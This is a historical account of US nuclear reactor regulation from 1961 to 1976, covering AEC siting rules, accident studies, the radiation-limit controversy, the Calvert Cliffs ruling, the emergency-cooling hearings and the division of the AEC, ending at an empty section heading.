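Early in 1961 the AEC published draft rules on where companies could build reactors. Its staff assumed a serious accident, estimated how far dangerous doses of radiation would reach, and used that estimate to calculate the size of the exclusion area around the plant and the minimum distance to the nearest population centre.

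Most of the criticism came from utilities and reactor manufacturers, which wanted plants near their customers and argued that good engineering could make up for a shorter distance. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had a subcommittee under Roy Shoults of General Electric rewrite the draft completely. The AEC's revision relied more on engineering and less on distance than the original. Mazuzan and Walker found that it included whole sections of the forum's text word for word.

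This is better evidence of capture than anything in the AEC's early efforts to recruit utilities, because it shows that industry acted deliberately and policy changed in the direction it wanted. It is not conclusive, because the AEC kept the minimum distance from population centres, which the forum wanted to remove, and the independent experts of the ACRS had also asked for flexible guides instead of a fixed rule. The change also need not have been against the public interest, if the engineering worked. But the AEC was less responsive to J. A. Swartout, a scientist at the Oak Ridge laboratory who wanted more caution. He objected that the rules used a thyroid dose of 300 rem, twice what he thought defensible. The AEC's director of biology and medicine replied that no generally accepted figure existed, and the AEC kept the 300 rem figure.

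Oliver Townsend, a New York State official, had asked the Joint Committee to hold public hearings on reactor siting. The AEC persuaded the committee that inviting written comments would serve the same purpose. Anyone could comment, but the companies had the engineers and the incentive to redraft a technical rule. The final version took effect in July 1962.

### Orders and sizes

In December 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a 515-megawatt reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey, and announced that the reactor would produce cheaper electricity than coal. General Electric sold the complete plant at a fixed price of about $66 million. The industry called such contracts "turnkey" because the utility only had to turn the key, and the manufacturer paid for any overrun. Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost heavily on the plants and soon stopped selling them this way, but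 by then they had convinced many utilities that nuclear power could compete.

Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, about 20 in 1966 and about 30 in 1967. Orders fell below ten in 1969 before recovering. The AEC and the Joint Committee, which had spent the 1950s coaxing companies into nuclear power, were now dealing with an industry that had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to want quick approvals.

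Reactors also got larger. In 1963 no American commercial plant produced as much as 300 megawatts. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity supplier in the middle of coal country, ordered two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each. No American commercial plant even half that size was yet running, and Oyster Creek did not enter commercial service until December 1969. Designers had to extrapolate from much smaller machines, and a mistake in one design could be repeated in several plants before anyone found it.

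Size affected the last barrier against an accident. The first Dresden reactor produced 630 megawatts of heat, about a third of which became electricity. If decay heat at shutdown is 6.5 per cent of full power, its core would still give off

0.065 × 630 ≈ 41 megawatts

A 1,100-megawatt plant produces about five times as much heat at full power, so its core would give off more than 200 megawatts at shutdown.

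Reviewers could reasonably expect a strong containment building to hold if a small core melted, but the molten fuel from a large one might burn through the reactor vessel and the concrete below it, a possibility that engineers nicknamed the China syndrome. Heat and gas might also burst the building. In 1966, while reviewing new reactors at Dresden and at Indian Point, near New York City, members of the ACRS concluded that they could no longer count on containment to survive a meltdown.

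A task force that the AEC appointed under William Ergen of Oak Ridge reached a similar conclusion in 1967. The AEC responded by requiring better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. Nobody had tested such a system at full scale, and its reliability was the subject of long hearings in 1972. The siting rules had encouraged companies to offer engineered safeguards in place of distance from populated areas, so doubts about the safeguards also raised doubts about whether the sites were safe.

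People near a proposed plant could object at the public hearing before construction, but only on matters the AEC accepted as its responsibility. When New Hampshire asked the AEC to consider the heat a plant would discharge into the Connecticut River, the agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1969.

### The 1965 accident study

In 1964, with the Price-Anderson Act due to expire in 1967, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update WASH-740, which had put the worst case at 3,400 deaths. Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff led the group that supervised the work. The agency hoped that seven years of engineering progress would make the results more reassuring.

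The new study produced worse estimates than the 1957 study. The Brookhaven team assumed a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, as much as ten times the size used in 1957. The team also had to allow for a large release, because nobody could prove that containment would always hold. Its drafts put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in property damage, and suggested that the disaster area could be the size of Pennsylvania. As in 1957, nobody could calculate a convincing probability for such an accident.

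The AEC never turned the drafts into a finished report. Its internal papers show that officials feared the effect of publication on public opinion and reactor licensing. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote to Holifield that a major accident now seemed less likely than in 1957 but could have greater consequences. He did not give the casualty figures. Congress renewed the act that year for another decade and kept the $560 million limit, which would have covered about 3 per cent of the highest damage estimate.

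Anderson demanded an accident study in 1956 and obtained a published one. In 1965 the committee accepted a letter instead, although reactor cores had grown and it was considering the same insurance law. In June 1973, after a Chicago public interest group threatened to sue, the AEC released the unpublished study under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that lets the public demand government records.

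### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the AEC-funded Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. The agency had asked Gofman in 1963 to set up a programme there on the health effects of radiation. In the autumn of 1969 they argued that if everyone in the country received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year, cancer would eventually kill about 16,000 more Americans every year.

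Their reasoning is easiest to follow in round numbers. Over 30 years, the permitted dose adds up to about 5 rem:

0.17 × 30 ≈ 5

They estimated from people exposed to much higher doses that each rem raised the cancer rate by about 1 per cent, so 5 rem would raise it by 5 per cent. The United States had about 320,000 cancer deaths a year, which gives

0.05 × 320,000 = 16,000

The estimate assumed that there was no threshold below which radiation was harmless, a question that had divided witnesses in 1957. It also assumed that radiation raised the rates of all cancers in roughly the same proportion, that a dose spread over decades did as much harm as the same dose received at once, and that the whole population would receive the full dose the limit allowed.

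The AEC first challenged the assumption that the whole population would reach the radiation limit. It saw no prospect of this, because nuclear power plants gave the average American far less than a thousandth of a rem a year. It also objected to predicting the effects of small, slow doses from those of large, rapid ones. Gofman and Tamplin replied that if plants could easily stay so far below the limit, the AEC should have no difficulty lowering it. They wanted it cut by at least a factor of ten. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since the AEC was defending the reactors' actual emissions while Gofman and Tamplin were objecting to the amount the rules allowed.

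On 18 November 1969 Gofman and Tamplin testified before the Senate Public Works Committee's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Their supplement to that testimony, *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans* (1969), challenged research on people exposed to radium. That research was one of the main foundations of the existing guidelines, and some experts took it as evidence for a practical threshold.

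The Joint Committee held its own hearings on the environmental effects of electricity production in the autumn of 1969 and early 1970. Gofman and Tamplin appeared in January and faced hostile questioning from Holifield, then the chairman. His committee had exclusive jurisdiction over radiation bills, but it could not prevent another committee from investigating pollution, so the critics also got a hearing before the Public Works subcommittee, which Holifield did not control.

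The AEC rejected the estimate but tightened its rules. In 1970 it required plants to keep their releases "as low as practicable", and in June 1971 it proposed numerical targets. Under these targets, a person at the edge of a plant's site would receive no more than about 0.005 rem a year from its releases, one hundredth of the existing limit for individuals.

In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences published a review of radiation risks to provide a scientific basis for protection standards. It also assumed that risk rose in proportion to dose. Its best estimate was that exposure at the old population limit would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 15,000. Gofman and Tamplin's first figure was therefore probably too high, but their case for a lower limit did not depend on the exact number.

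### Minnesota

The AEC was also under pressure from Minnesota, where Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi upstream of Minneapolis and St Paul. Both cities took drinking water from the river. In 1969 the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency issued the plant a permit that limited some radioactive releases to a few per cent of what the AEC allowed, and the company sued.

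The case was about pre-emption, the principle that federal law can displace state law on the same subject. A 1959 law prepared by the Joint Committee let the AEC hand the states control of some radioactive materials but required it to keep control of the construction and operation of reactors. Minnesota argued that a state could still set stricter limits, since a plant that met them would also meet the AEC's. The company argued that Congress wanted one national judgement about reactor safety, which differing state limits would undermine.

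In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota*, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the company in September 1971. It relied partly on the Joint Committee's report on the 1959 law, in which the committee had rejected dual regulation of radiation hazards. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without writing an opinion. A state could still regulate a nuclear plant for reasons other than radiation, and it could argue for stricter radiation standards before the AEC, but it could not set them itself. The AEC had already proposed national targets close to the limits Minnesota had tried to impose before the appeals court ruled.

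## 1971–1974: Court rulings, the cooling-system hearings and the division of the commission

### Calvert Cliffs

In July 1971, two months before Minnesota lost its case, a different federal appeals court ruled against the AEC. A citizens' group had sued over the agency's rules on environmental damage. The group's immediate concern was a nuclear plant that Baltimore Gas and Electric was building at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. It relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which had taken effect on 1 January 1970 and applied to every federal agency.

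Section 101 of NEPA required the government to use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, consistent with its other aims. Section 102 set out a procedure that agencies had to follow "to the fullest extent possible". Before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency had to write a detailed statement of the likely damage, the alternatives, and any resources the action would commit irreversibly. It also had to consult other agencies with relevant expertise, make the statement public, and keep it with the proposal throughout the agency's own reviews.

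NEPA gave the AEC authority over hazards other than radiation, which it had said it lacked in the New Hampshire case. The agency took eleven months to adopt rules for using this authority, and the rules were narrow. According to a short history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials believed that nuclear plants did less environmental harm than coal, and they feared that full reviews would hold up licences. Their regulatory staff was already overwhelmed. Between 1965 and 1970 its caseload had grown by about 600 per cent and its size by only about 50 per cent, so the work per person had risen nearly fivefold:

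7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7

Judge Skelly Wright's opinion for a unanimous court struck down four of the AEC's rules. Representative John Dingell of Michigan had the opinion printed in full in the Congressional Record (1971).

| The AEC's rule | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Hearing boards would consider environmental effects only if someone at the hearing raised them | Outsiders would not always have the money and information to do so, and the duty belonged to the AEC |
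| Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at hearings announced before 4 March 1971 | NEPA had been in force for 14 months by then |
| The AEC would accept another agency's certificate that a plant met pollution standards | A plant could meet the standards and still do more harm than its benefits justified |
| If a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would not consider changes until the company applied to operate it | By then the changes might cost too much to make |

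Wright called the AEC's interpretation of the law "crabbed" and wrote that it "makes a mockery of the Act". His reasoning on the last rule resembled Justice Douglas's dissent in the Fermi reactor case ten years earlier. In that case, the Supreme Court had let the AEC postpone its definitive finding on safety, but Wright ruled that the agency could not postpone environmental decisions in the same way. He told the agency to consider seriously whether to halt construction during its reviews.

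The Joint Committee could have pressed the AEC for similar changes but had little reason to, because it was urging the agency to license plants faster. The AEC defended its rules as a way to avoid delays when the country was short of electricity. Wright, who was not bound by that priority, thought an urgent need for power might justify a time limit on a particular review but not a general ban on raising environmental issues.

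NEPA had also become law without going through the Joint Committee. Because the law applied to the whole government, the committee's exclusive jurisdiction over atomic energy could not shield the AEC from it. NEPA's main sponsor, Senator Henry Jackson, sat on the Joint Committee but handled the bill as chairman of the Senate Interior Committee. In the House, the Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee held hearings in December 1970 on how agencies were applying the law. Dingell told the House that the court's ruling corroborated that committee's report.

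The judges could compare the AEC's rules with the statute without expertise in reactors, but this approach also limited what they could do. Wright thought a court probably could not overturn an agency's final balance of costs and benefits unless that balance was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. The AEC could still license the plant if it followed the procedure properly.

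### A new chairman addresses the industry

Glenn Seaborg resigned that July after ten years as the AEC's chairman. President Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an assistant director of the Office of Management and Budget. Schlesinger and another new commissioner, William Doub, decided that the AEC should accept the ruling, and their colleagues agreed. The AEC announced on 26 August that it would not appeal. Utilities with nearly finished plants protested, fearing long delays.

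On 20 October Schlesinger explained himself to industry groups meeting in Bal Harbour, Florida. He said that the AEC had been right to promote and protect nuclear power at the start, but that the industry was now approaching maturity and should no longer expect the agency "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He described the AEC's role as "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest". *AEC to Nuclear Industry* (1971), in Science News, summarized his message in its headline as "We're No Longer Your Protector".

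No AEC chairman had spoken to the industry this way before, but the law still gave the agency its dual mandate. Schlesinger's referee would also do less than the court had ordered. Wright had written that the AEC must look for environmental damage itself, not "sit back, like an umpire" and settle only the disputes that others brought to it. The speech is good evidence that the agency could change course under a new chairman, although this one came from outside and had just inherited a defeat in court.

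### Getting water back into the core

By 1971 the AEC could no longer count on the containment building of a large reactor to survive a meltdown, so public safety after a major pipe break depended on the emergency core cooling system.

At full power, the centres of the fuel pellets in a large reactor are at about 4,000°F. Cooling water keeps the cladding, the thin metal tube around the pellets, at about 600°F. If a main pipe breaks, the water turns to steam and rushes out, which engineers call blowdown. The cladding then heats up quickly, and the emergency system has to cover the core with water again within about a minute.

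If the water arrives too late, the cladding tubes swell and burst. Swollen tubes can block the narrow channels between them, so less water gets through. The cladding is a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. Cold water may then shatter the tubes and leave a pile of fuel that is much harder to cool.

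Engineers had designed the emergency cooling systems largely from computer calculations. Late in 1970 and early in 1971 they tested the predictions at the AEC's station in Idaho, in tests called semiscale experiments. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and electricity supplied the heat. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure stopped the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break.

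The computer programs failed to predict what happened in the experiments, even though the model was much simpler than a real reactor. The AEC used the same kind of calculation to decide whether the emergency systems in real plants would work. The experiments did not show that a real reactor would behave the same way, because the model differed in design as well as size, and its water followed different channels.

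Harold Price, the director of regulation, gave a task force a month to report on the problem. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC meanwhile tried to keep the experimental results quiet and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep informed. Early in May 1971, about six months after the experiments began, Seaborg wrote to Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, that a review of emergency cooling would delay some licences. Other officials then asked the committee for more research money.

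The AEC published interim criteria on 29 June, before it had resolved the technical questions. Companies had to calculate that, after a pipe break,

- the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F (1,260°C);
- no more than 1 per cent of the cladding would react with water or steam;
- the core would keep a shape that water could still cool;
- the system would go on removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

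Price told reporters that nobody could guarantee absolute safety but that he was confident the systems would work. The NRC's history says that the criteria would force some plants to reduce their power. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter sympathetic to the critics and written soon after the dispute, says that every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them.

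### The critics find allies in the laboratories

The critics who made the issue famous belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, noticed an official announcement that gave the public 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant near Boston. He persuaded the UCS to join him, and they filed the request hours before the deadline. While preparing for the hearing, they learned of the Idaho experiments from a group in Chicago.

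In July the UCS published a report that made the evening news on two national networks. The group had scaled up the AEC's 1957 accident study, WASH-740, to the larger reactors then coming into use. It estimated that a release in unfavourable weather could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. The group did not yet know much about reactors. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who became its main technical expert, later admitted that he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two common designs.

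In November, Kendall, Ford and a colleague visited the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory and learned that experiments there had shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below what the interim criteria allowed. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85 per cent of the rods in a core might swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a cooling channel. An Oak Ridge manager told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. Headquarters had stopped paying for these experiments in June. William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, had protested that "no one really knows what will happen" in a core that loses its coolant.

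Ford also questioned witnesses at the licensing hearing for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City, and the hearing board told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim criteria. Arguing the same point at every plant risked delaying all of them, so the AEC decided to hold one national hearing on the criteria.

### The hearing

The hearing ran, with long breaks, from 27 January 1972 to July 1973. It took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups called the Consolidated National Intervenors. The UCS supplied the coalition's technical case. Its lawyer was Myron Cherry, who had also worked on the Calvert Cliffs suit.

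The AEC controlled the proceedings. The board that heard the evidence consisted of its own employees, and its five commissioners would make the decision. The intervenors could not compel anyone to testify or produce documents. The AEC also refused to make members of the ACRS available for questioning, although the committee later answered the intervenors' questions in writing (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). But the AEC released many internal memoranda when Cherry threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and others reached him in unmarked envelopes.

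One memorandum came from Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that analysed reactor system performance, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. On 1 June 1971, four weeks before the AEC published the interim criteria, they told the task force that the performance of the cooling systems "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing". Colmar testified that reactors should run at lower power until better experiments were available, and called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". He had found problems in the manufacturers' calculations nearly a year before the Idaho experiments. The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory job that January, and Colmar had asked for a transfer.

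Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, raised his hand when Cherry asked whether any of its witnesses could not personally support their joint testimony. He explained that if one variable in the calculations were only 20 per cent lower, some systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that a difference of that size was within the uncertainty of the measurements. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, still thought the criteria were cautious enough, but he agreed that Lauben understood this part of the subject better than he did.

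Philip Rittenhouse, who had run the fuel-rod experiments at Oak Ridge, said that many of his colleagues shared his reservations. When asked to prove it, he read out 28 names, including that of Cottrell, who had written to headquarters in December that Oak Ridge was not certain the criteria would give reasonable assurance of safety. One of Cottrell's superiors had then tried to get the letter back by calling it a draft.

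These witnesses disagreed with the AEC about how much it knew. They had not shown that the cooling systems would fail, and Hanauer and most of the regulatory leadership believed that safety margins elsewhere in the calculations made up for the gaps in knowledge. In their closing statements, all the manufacturers except General Electric went further and argued that the criteria were too strict. The intervenors had a strong case that the evidence was too thin to justify such confidence. Kendall and Ford concluded that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all, but that conclusion required a judgement about how much uncertainty the public should accept.

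The UCS could bring out the disagreement partly because its members did not work for the AEC. Kendall testified that the experts at Oak Ridge knew more about the subject than he did, but "they are not heard". This was an unusual kind of fire-alarm oversight, because the knowledge had been inside the agency all along and outsiders without any special authority had to draw it out in public. The Joint Committee had the legal right to the same information and a staff to look for it.

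The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed changes to the criteria that April, and the commissioners adopted most of them on 28 December. The final rule lowered the limit on cladding temperature by 100°F, to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It also limited oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point and specified in more detail how companies had to do the calculations. The regulators thought some plants might have to reduce their power by as much as 20 per cent until they improved their systems. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, because a lower limit did not provide the missing experimental evidence. His objection was fair, though the rule did leave less room for optimistic assumptions.

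In the autumn of 1972, without waiting for the result of the cooling-system hearings, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. Critics of the cooling systems fared worse in court than the opponents of Calvert Cliffs had. A federal appeals court upheld Pilgrim's operating licence in June 1974 (*Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). In May 1975 it also upheld the AEC's refusal to close 20 plants or reduce their power (*Nader v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The AEC had lost over Calvert Cliffs because its rules conflicted with the text of a statute, but the judges largely left the technical question of whether a reactor had enough emergency cooling to the agency.

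### Who controlled the research

The regulators were short of evidence partly because Milton Shaw, rather than they, ran the AEC's safety research. Shaw was director of the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, and his main job was to develop new reactors, above all the fast breeder. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho in which engineers would stage a real loss of coolant, was supposed to supply the data the regulators needed. In the mid-1960s they hoped to have its results in time to judge the new generation of large plants, but by early 1970 Shaw's division did not expect the main tests to begin until late 1974.

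Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, found several causes for the delay. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the work badly. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of the tests from studying an uncontrolled accident to studying emergency cooling. The reactor had to be redesigned, and construction virtually stopped for two years. Shaw then insisted on very strict quality standards. Phillips objected that these made little sense for a reactor meant to undergo an accident, but Shaw did not want faulty parts to spoil the results.

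Money was also tight because the government was paying for the Vietnam War and domestic programmes. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing reactors it considered safe. The AEC replied that it had issued construction permits, not operating licences, and admitted that many safety questions remained. Its answer showed how much the two-step licensing procedure had allowed it to postpone.

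The Bureau of the Budget did not grant the increases the AEC wanted, so Shaw had to choose which research to fund. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, while spending on breeder safety rose to $7 million in fiscal year 1970. The AEC's regulators and the ACRS wanted more work on water-cooled reactors, including designs that could contain a melted core, but only the commissioners could direct Shaw's budget, and they supported him.

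The Joint Committee also put the breeder first. Holifield called it "indispensable" and complained that the AEC was not developing it quickly enough. Walker concludes that Shaw followed the committee's priorities as well as the commissioners'. The manufacturers thought much of the AEC's safety research was unnecessary and resisted paying for more of it themselves. They benefited from regulators not having inconvenient data, but it was the AEC and the committee that chose to put the breeder first.

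Shaw could also control what researchers published. At the hearing, Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, said that Shaw's division reviewed the contractor's reports before publication. The division had made his laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the semiscale experiments implied for real cooling systems. When Cherry asked Shaw whether this was censorship, Shaw accepted the word, with qualifications, and said reports should contain facts rather than speculation. Haire believed the division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public. He later lost his post, though his employer denied this was punishment.

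Shaw fared badly as a witness. Ford asked him whether a heat-transfer formula in the criteria described steady or rapidly changing conditions, which mattered because conditions in a blowdown change from one second to the next. Shaw could not say. He also could not name any document he had used for his testimony.

In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker, whose state of Tennessee included Oak Ridge, proposed taking safety research away from Shaw, but his colleagues on the Joint Committee would not agree. Schlesinger joined the committee's senior members in defending Shaw, despite what he had told the industry in Florida. He had also told the director of Oak Ridge that its scientists should testify "fully and without reservation". The hearing later made him angry with his staff for assuring him that the criteria were sound.

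Schlesinger left to run the Central Intelligence Agency early in 1973. His successor was Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had been a commissioner for only six months. In mid-May she carried out a reorganization much like the one Baker had proposed. A new division under Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the ACRS, took over safety research on conventional reactors, and Shaw kept the breeder. The Joint Committee's senior members had supported Shaw, but Ray won the committee's approval with the help of its newer members. A few weeks later Shaw resigned at her request.

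Ray had given the researchers a director who was not also trying to build the breeder reactor, but they still worked for an agency that had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

### Dividing the AEC

In 1957 a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff had expected the case for a separate regulator to grow stronger once nuclear power became commercial. By 1973 utilities had ordered well over 100 reactors, and critics routinely compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The AEC had also just abandoned a plan to bury radioactive waste in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas. It had announced the plan in 1970 without studying the site thoroughly, and the state geologist's doubts had proved justified.

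Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and President Ford signed it on the 11th. The act abolished the AEC and gave its work to two new bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA).

| AEC function | New body |
|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting civilian reactors and nuclear materials, and writing safety rules | NRC |
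| The ACRS and the boards that held licensing hearings | NRC |
| Research to check the safety of licensed plants | NRC |
| Developing new reactors, including the breeder | ERDA |
| Making nuclear weapons and enriching uranium | ERDA |
| The national laboratories | ERDA |

The NRC had five commissioners, like the AEC, but no duty to promote nuclear power. It had its own research office and could license some of ERDA's facilities, including demonstration breeder reactors. The separation was incomplete in practice because ERDA owned the laboratories and test reactors, so the NRC had to pay ERDA for much of the research it needed. ERDA had a single administrator and also took over research on coal, solar and geothermal energy from other federal agencies.

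Plenty of evidence indicates that Congress meant to end the conflict of duties. The act stated that separating regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut presented the committee report on the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The report compared the AEC's budgets for regulation and development with the growth of the industry, and proposed naming the regulator the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission.

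The White House cared at least as much about increasing the energy supply. Nixon asked for a single energy research agency in June 1973, and the Arab oil embargo that October made the idea urgent. The embargo also gave him a reason to want a separate regulator, which could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. An army engineer who worked at the AEC during its last years recalled both motives in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, but was not sure he fully understood the story even then.

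Critics could support a regulator with no stake in selling reactors, while supporters of nuclear power could hope that such a regulator would win back public trust and speed up licensing. Members of Congress could therefore vote for the act without deciding whether the country was building reactors too quickly.

Holifield's sponsorship shows how wide the bill's appeal was. A White House memorandum to Ford, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), names him as the sponsor. He had spent much of his time on the Joint Committee urging the AEC to build more reactors, but he also chaired the House Government Operations Committee, which dealt with the organization of federal agencies, and he handled the bill there. The bill served two possible motives. He may have come to accept the critics' argument about the dual mandate, or he may equally have wanted to free the breeder programme from quarrels over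 licensing and give it a home in a larger energy agency.

The NRC and ERDA began work on 19 January 1975. The act had not changed the Joint Committee's powers, so its 18 members oversaw both the NRC and ERDA's nuclear programmes until the committee lost those powers in 1977.

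## 1974–1977: The committee loses its jurisdiction and is abolished

### Why the committee outlived the AEC

The Joint Committee outlasted the AEC by two years and eight months. By law it received every bill that mainly concerned the AEC or "the development, use, or control of atomic energy", so it had jurisdiction over the subject as well as the agency. The NRC and ERDA's nuclear programmes still needed authorizations, and the committee continued to write them.

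The Government Operations committees, which handled the bill to divide the AEC, had no reason to reorganize Congress at the same time. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) said the bill aimed for "more efficient management" of federal functions.

The new arrangement nevertheless gave the Joint Committee no say over ERDA's research on non-nuclear energy. Some members wanted to turn it into a joint committee on energy, but others resisted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's commitment to nuclear power weakened during these years. This mattered because the committee had almost always got its way when its members were united.

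### Symington's complaint

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, was a member of the committee and one of its sharpest critics. He had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee about the weapons stationed overseas. He joined the Joint Committee in January 1971, reportedly to get this information.

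He said he was shocked by what he found there. The committee seemed to him to have almost no independence from the AEC and the Pentagon. In 1973 the *New York Times* reported that he was disturbed by the "most unbelievable influence" of Hyman Rickover, then a vice admiral. The committee's staff appeared allied with the officers who wanted more nuclear-powered ships and submarines, which cost billions of dollars.

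Symington's complaint differed from that of the reactor safety critics. He objected to a closed circle of legislators, staff and officers that included no electricity companies. He also objected on behalf of other senators, who had to vote on weapons and treaties without the facts.

On 8 July 1974 he introduced a bill requiring the committee's senators to report to the Senate twice in each session on nuclear energy, weapons and policy. Melvin Price, the committee's chairman, proposed extending the reports to the House. The committee replaced both proposals with its own bill, which required one report a year, by 30 June. Members were to present it, as far as possible, in open session and in unclassified form.

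The Office of Management and Budget wrote in *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a file of advice to the President on whether to sign the bill, that many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed". In the same file, the AEC said existing hearings and reports already served the bill's purpose and were "readily available to all Members". In its own report on the bill, the Joint Committee listed its many publications but said a yearly summary could still help.

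These opinions are compatible, since a member of Congress could have had many volumes of published hearings and still not known where the weapons were. President Ford signed the bill in December, but it did not give other committees access to restricted data, and the Joint Committee still chose what to include in its reports. The committee had conceded very little, which may be why it supported the bill unanimously. The second report, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Development, use, and control of nuclear energy* (1976), came out on 19 July, almost three weeks after the deadline.

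### A second committee in the House

A more serious threat came from a select committee reviewing the House committee system under Richard Bolling, another Missouri Democrat. In 1974 it recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the Joint Committee, as part of a plan to redraw jurisdictions throughout the House. Many committee chairmen stood to lose by the plan. The House adopted an alternative instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the House of Representatives*.

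The alternative still weakened the Joint Committee. On 8 October 1974, three days before Ford signed the act dividing the AEC, the House told its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs to continuously review all laws and programmes on "non-military nuclear energy", including nuclear waste disposal. Interior could not report nuclear bills, which still went to the Joint Committee, but it could call witnesses, publish evidence and build a staff who understood the subject. Critics no longer had to persuade the Joint Committee to hear them, or wait for a pollution subcommittee to take an interest, as Gofman and Tamplin had in 1969.

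The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs used its new authority to hold a series of hearings, *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1976). By February 1976 it had reached the sixth part, which filled 543 pages and dealt with safeguards in the domestic industry, meaning measures to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands.

### The old members leave

Seven of the committee's 18 members did not return when a new Congress met in January 1975. Chet Holifield, on the committee since 1946, and Craig Hosmer, on it since 1958, left the House. George Aiken and Wallace Bennett, who had both joined the committee in 1959, retired from the Senate, as did Alan Bible. Senator Peter Dominick and Representative Orval Hansen lost their seats.

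Five of the nine senators followed at the end of 1976. Symington retired, as did John Pastore, who had joined in 1953 and was now chairman. Joseph Montoya, John Tunney and James Buckley lost their seats in the November elections. Price was the only founding member left.

These departures removed most of the people who had defended the committee for decades. The two most senior members who stayed also had less reason to fight for it. Price became chairman of the House Armed Services Committee in 1975, and Henry Jackson chaired the Senate Interior Committee. Both could expect their committees to gain some of the Joint Committee's work if Congress broke it up. There is no proof that this influenced them, but Holifield would have had much more to lose at the height of his influence.

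### The engineers who resigned

In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division because they no longer believed its reactors were safe. Robert Pollard, who managed licence reviews at the NRC, resigned at about the same time. He accused the agency of licensing plants while serious safety problems remained unsolved.

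The Joint Committee called them to testify. The General Electric engineers said that so many defects in design, construction and operation had accumulated that a serious accident was certain, with only its time and place unknown. Bridenbaugh had managed the company's review of a containment design used at many plants, after new calculations raised doubts about the forces it would have to withstand in an accident.

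The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March. The record, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills two volumes and 1,797 pages, including 19 appendixes. The committee gave the critics a full hearing and published what they said, which is evidence against the idea that it simply protected the industry. But these men had worked on reactors for years, and the committee heard from them only after they had quit their jobs and gone to the press. Its right to be "fully and currently informed" applied to agencies, and did not give it direct knowledge of what worried General Electric's engineers.

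### "Stacking the Deck"

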